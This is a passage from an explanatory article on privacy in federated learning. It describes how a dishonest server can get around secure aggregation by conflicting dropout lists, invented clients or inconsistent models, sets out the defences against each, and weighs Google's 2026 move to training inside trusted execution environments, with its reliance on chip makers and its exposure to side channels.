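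This consistency round adds one more exchange of messages. With signatures of 64 bytes, a common size, a client in a round of 1,000 downloads up to 64 kilobytes of them, which is small compared with a masked update of several megabytes. The higher threshold may be a bigger drawback. It has to exceed half the clients even if none of them collude, so a round of 100 clients can complete with at most 49 dropouts.

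If the server sends every client the same list falsely reporting that one client dropped out, that client's update is left out of the sum, but the self-mask still hides it.

### Inventing clients

The server can also invent clients, as it did when it played four of the five hospitals in the earlier example. If the fake clients send zeros, the sum is the real client's update. Boenisch and colleagues first published this attack in January 2023 under the title *Is Federated Learning a Practical PET Yet?* (PET stands for privacy-enhancing technology). They concluded that people should take part only if they trust the server or add enough noise themselves.

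Splitting the noise among the clients gives little protection, because the fake clients leave out their share. Boenisch and colleagues also had the server tamper with the model so that updates revealed more, and they recovered recognisable images and sentences despite the noise.

The attack needs a server that can add devices and choose which ones take part. Boenisch and colleagues point out that Google researchers had already shown both to be possible when they added 189 of their own devices to the Gboard training system for a research project. An attacker could use the same access.

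Zero-knowledge proofs that clients trained correctly don't protect against fake clients, which could train correctly too. The server knows their updates and could subtract them. Looking for suspicious behaviour is also unreliable. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested such checks on hospital models, with fake clients that tried to spoil the model. One method gave no weight to fakes that sent identical updates, even when they made up 60 per cent of the group. But when each fake added its own random noise, the fakes looked less alike than the honest hospitals did, and by round 26 five of them held all the weight. The method also compares individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

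The usual defence against fake clients is an identity registry. The work is mostly organisational, because someone independent of the server has to check that each key belongs to a separate person or institution. Boenisch and colleagues warn that a server could otherwise register its fake clients before training begins. A hospital registry can be six names in a contract. Daly and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a robust defence on the scale of millions of phones was still an open problem. Jiang and colleagues' self-selection scheme doesn't avoid the problem, because it also needs a trusted registry.

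### Sending different models

The server can isolate one client's update even when every participant is genuine. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows that the server can send the real model to one client and a tampered model to the rest, built so that training on it always gives an update of zero. If three clients' updates would have been 12, 7 and 30, the server now receives 12 + 0 + 0, which is the first client's update. The attack would work even if a trusted third party computed the sum, because the server changes the inputs and not the protocol.

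Clients could block this crude version by refusing to take part when their update is entirely zero. Pasquini and colleagues also built a subtler version that used only two of the model's roughly 280,000 parameters. The server sets these so that the target's update for them is non-zero only if a particular photograph is in its training batch, and everybody else's is zero. Two extra zeros in an update give a client no reason to be suspicious. With batches of up to 128 images, the attack correctly determined whether the photograph was present about 99 per cent of the time.

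Clients can protect themselves by checking that they all received the same model. They could sign and compare short fingerprints of it. This adds a round of messages, though protocols that set up new keys each time can combine it with the key exchange. It is more efficient to derive the pairwise masks partly from the model. Pasquini and colleagues proposed this for the 2017 protocol, and *Flamingo* does it by adding the model's fingerprint to the seed.

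In the earlier example, client 1 adds the masks 45 and 81. If clients 2 and 3 hold a different model from client 1, they generate different numbers, say 18 and 23, for the masks they share with client 1. They still agree on the mask they share with each other, 60.

| Client | Update | Masks | Upload modulo 100, before the self-mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | + 45 + 81 | 38 |
| 2 | 0 | − 18 + 60 | 42 |
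| 3 | 0 | − 23 − 60 | 17 |
| Sum modulo 100 | 12 | 85 | 97 |

The server gets 97 instead of 12 and can't correct it because the leftover 85 is random. The honest clients don't have to exchange any extra messages.

The check doesn't work for protocols that combine updates from different rounds, since their clients hold different models by design. It also can't detect a server that sends the same tampered model to everyone. Boenisch and colleagues explain that clients can't easily spot tampering themselves because they see the model only in the rounds they join and don't know how the other clients' data should have changed it. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) still lists inconsistent models as a threat.

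Distributed noise has a different effect here than against fake clients. The genuine clients still add their share, so the limit on ε holds. But Pasquini and colleagues point out that any leak now comes from one known client instead of an anonymous group.

| What the server does | Defence | Cost | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives clients conflicting lists of dropouts | Signatures and a consistency round | One more round, and a threshold above half | Leaving a client out of the sum |
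| Invents clients | An independent identity registry | An organisation that checks identities | Enrolling real devices that the server's owner controls |
| Sends different models | Masks that depend on the model | One short calculation, as long as there is a registry | Sending everyone the same tampered model |

The six hospitals can use all three defences, so leaving them out would be hard to justify. With a threshold of five, the protocol can still finish if one hospital drops out. Even if three hospitals collude with the server, every sum includes at least two honest inputs. The same threshold meets the stricter condition for malicious parties, since 2 × 5 is more than 6 + 3.

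### Google moves the training off the phone

Google's older system, which combined secure aggregation with noise, was meant for an honest-but-curious server, and users had no way to check what the server was doing. On 2 October 2026, Google published a blog post, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, announcing a replacement for training Gboard models. In the paper of the same name, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which phones upload their encrypted training data instead of model updates.

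The system relies on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas in server processors made by AMD and Intel. The processor encrypts the memory of a program running there so that the machine's owner can't read it. In a process called attestation, it also signs a report containing a fingerprint of the program, which lets others check remotely what is running.

1. Google writes a training program and an access policy, which names the only programs that may process the data, and publishes both in a public log.
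2. A phone fetches an encryption key from a key service that itself runs in protected hardware. It checks that the log includes the service's software and the access policy.
3. The phone encrypts its data, attaches the policy, and uploads it. It can then go offline.
4. The key service gives the decryption key only to programs named in the policy, after checking their attestation.
5. Those programs train the model inside the protected hardware and release only versions with noise added.

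The key service also records each program's progress. This stops an operator from restarting an old round to get the same result with fresh noise, which would reveal more about the data. If the program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206, it can resume from between rounds 200 and 205, but no earlier.

Phones no longer have to train the model, so many more can contribute. When the older system trained a Japanese model, 35.5 million phones were available, but 20.5 million never received a task and 6.5 million couldn't finish theirs. The new system can also plan each phone's participation in advance, because it has all the data before training starts. The model needs less noise when each phone contributes less often and with longer gaps between contributions.

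| Measure | Older system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Phones whose data trained the Japanese model | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
| Time taken to gather their contributions | 38 days, including training | About 6 days, before training |
| Most rounds that included one phone, English model | 8 of 5,000 | 3 of 5,000 |
| Noise needed for the same privacy guarantee, English model | 9.54 times the clipping limit | 5.16 times |
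| Time to train an English model | 2 months | 3 weeks |

In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, a model from the new system matched the existing English model on typing speed and on how often people corrected its suggestions. Its privacy budget, measured in zCDP, was 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the existing model. By the formula in the previous section, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, this threefold cut lowers the limit on ε by less than half, from about 8.3 to 4.7. The largest models so far have had 10 million parameters.

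### What users of the new system have to trust

Users no longer have to trust Google to add the noise, because outsiders can read the program that does it. Fake clients are also less of a threat, since the program adds all the noise itself instead of relying on other phones. But users have to trust other things instead.

The privacy guarantee now depends on the chip maker. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the key service in detail and assumes that the hardware manufacturer doesn't collude with the company running the system. Auditors could spot a program that leaks data, but only if they read the public log. The software that checks the log on each phone still comes from Google.

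Hardware can also leak information through side channels, such as how long a program runs or which parts of memory it uses. Cheu and colleagues state that their system does not yet protect against them. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026) addresses this weakness. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the root seed behind an AMD server chip's attestation key. Someone with that seed could try to pass off a different program as the approved one.

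*Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) argues that forging an attestation takes cutting-edge expertise. That requirement is less of a barrier for a company that owns the machines and can hire hardware specialists than for a researcher faking results, the case the paper considers.

A successful attack would also expose more than in the older system. Someone who got past the masks there would have found model updates, but here they would find the training data itself. The key service deletes its keys after a set period, which limits how long the uploads stay readable, but Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't verify the deletion schedule.

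Protected hardware is also vulnerable if a program saves its progress on an ordinary disk, because the operator can give it an old copy. Takagi and Hasegawa (2025), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, show that when a training method's noise is linked from one round to the next, repeating a round with different clients can reveal the earlier noise. Their solution has randomly chosen clients check the saved state in each round. A forged state would pass with a probability of around one in 100 million, and each client does only a small, fixed amount of extra work. Google's key service instead keeps the record in the protected memory of several machines. Restarting the machines to erase the record would also destroy the keys, so the operator would lose the data.

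### Cryptography, hardware, or both

Cryptographic guarantees have proofs and don't depend on any manufacturer. But clients have to do more work, fake clients can undermine the assumption about how many clients are honest, and the protocol usually provides only a sum.

Trusted hardware can run almost any program, including the best methods for adding noise, and it lets phones upload once and disconnect. It also makes the semi-honest assumption easier to defend, because attestation gives evidence that the server is running the published code. But a single flaw in a chip can expose every record the chip processes.

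Google has also combined secure aggregation with protected hardware. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, May 2026), phones encrypt their values so that the server can add them up without decrypting any of them. A committee of phones helps to decrypt only the total, with noise added, much as in Willow. The server does this inside protected hardware, which shows that it is running the public code. Gascón and Raykova keep both layers because they expect researchers to go on regularly finding new side channels. An attacker who breaks into the hardware would find only encrypted values and would still need the committee's help to read one.

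Google's first use for the second layer of protection is Android's SafetyCore, a service that supports features such as warnings about unwanted content. Google needs only totals to measure how accurate its detection models are across many phones. Training the Gboard models takes much more computation on each person's data, and that system decrypts the data inside the hardware, without the second layer. The stronger protection is therefore available for counting but not yet for Google's new training method.

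The choice is different for the six hospitals. If they need only a sum, cryptography with a registry and a consistency round already protects them from the computing centre, and protected hardware would be an additional safeguard. If they need to compare records across hospitals, methods that use a common mask let one colluding hospital expose all the others. Protected hardware could compare the records without giving any hospital such a mask, as long as the hospitals check the attestation and the program releases only the agreed results.
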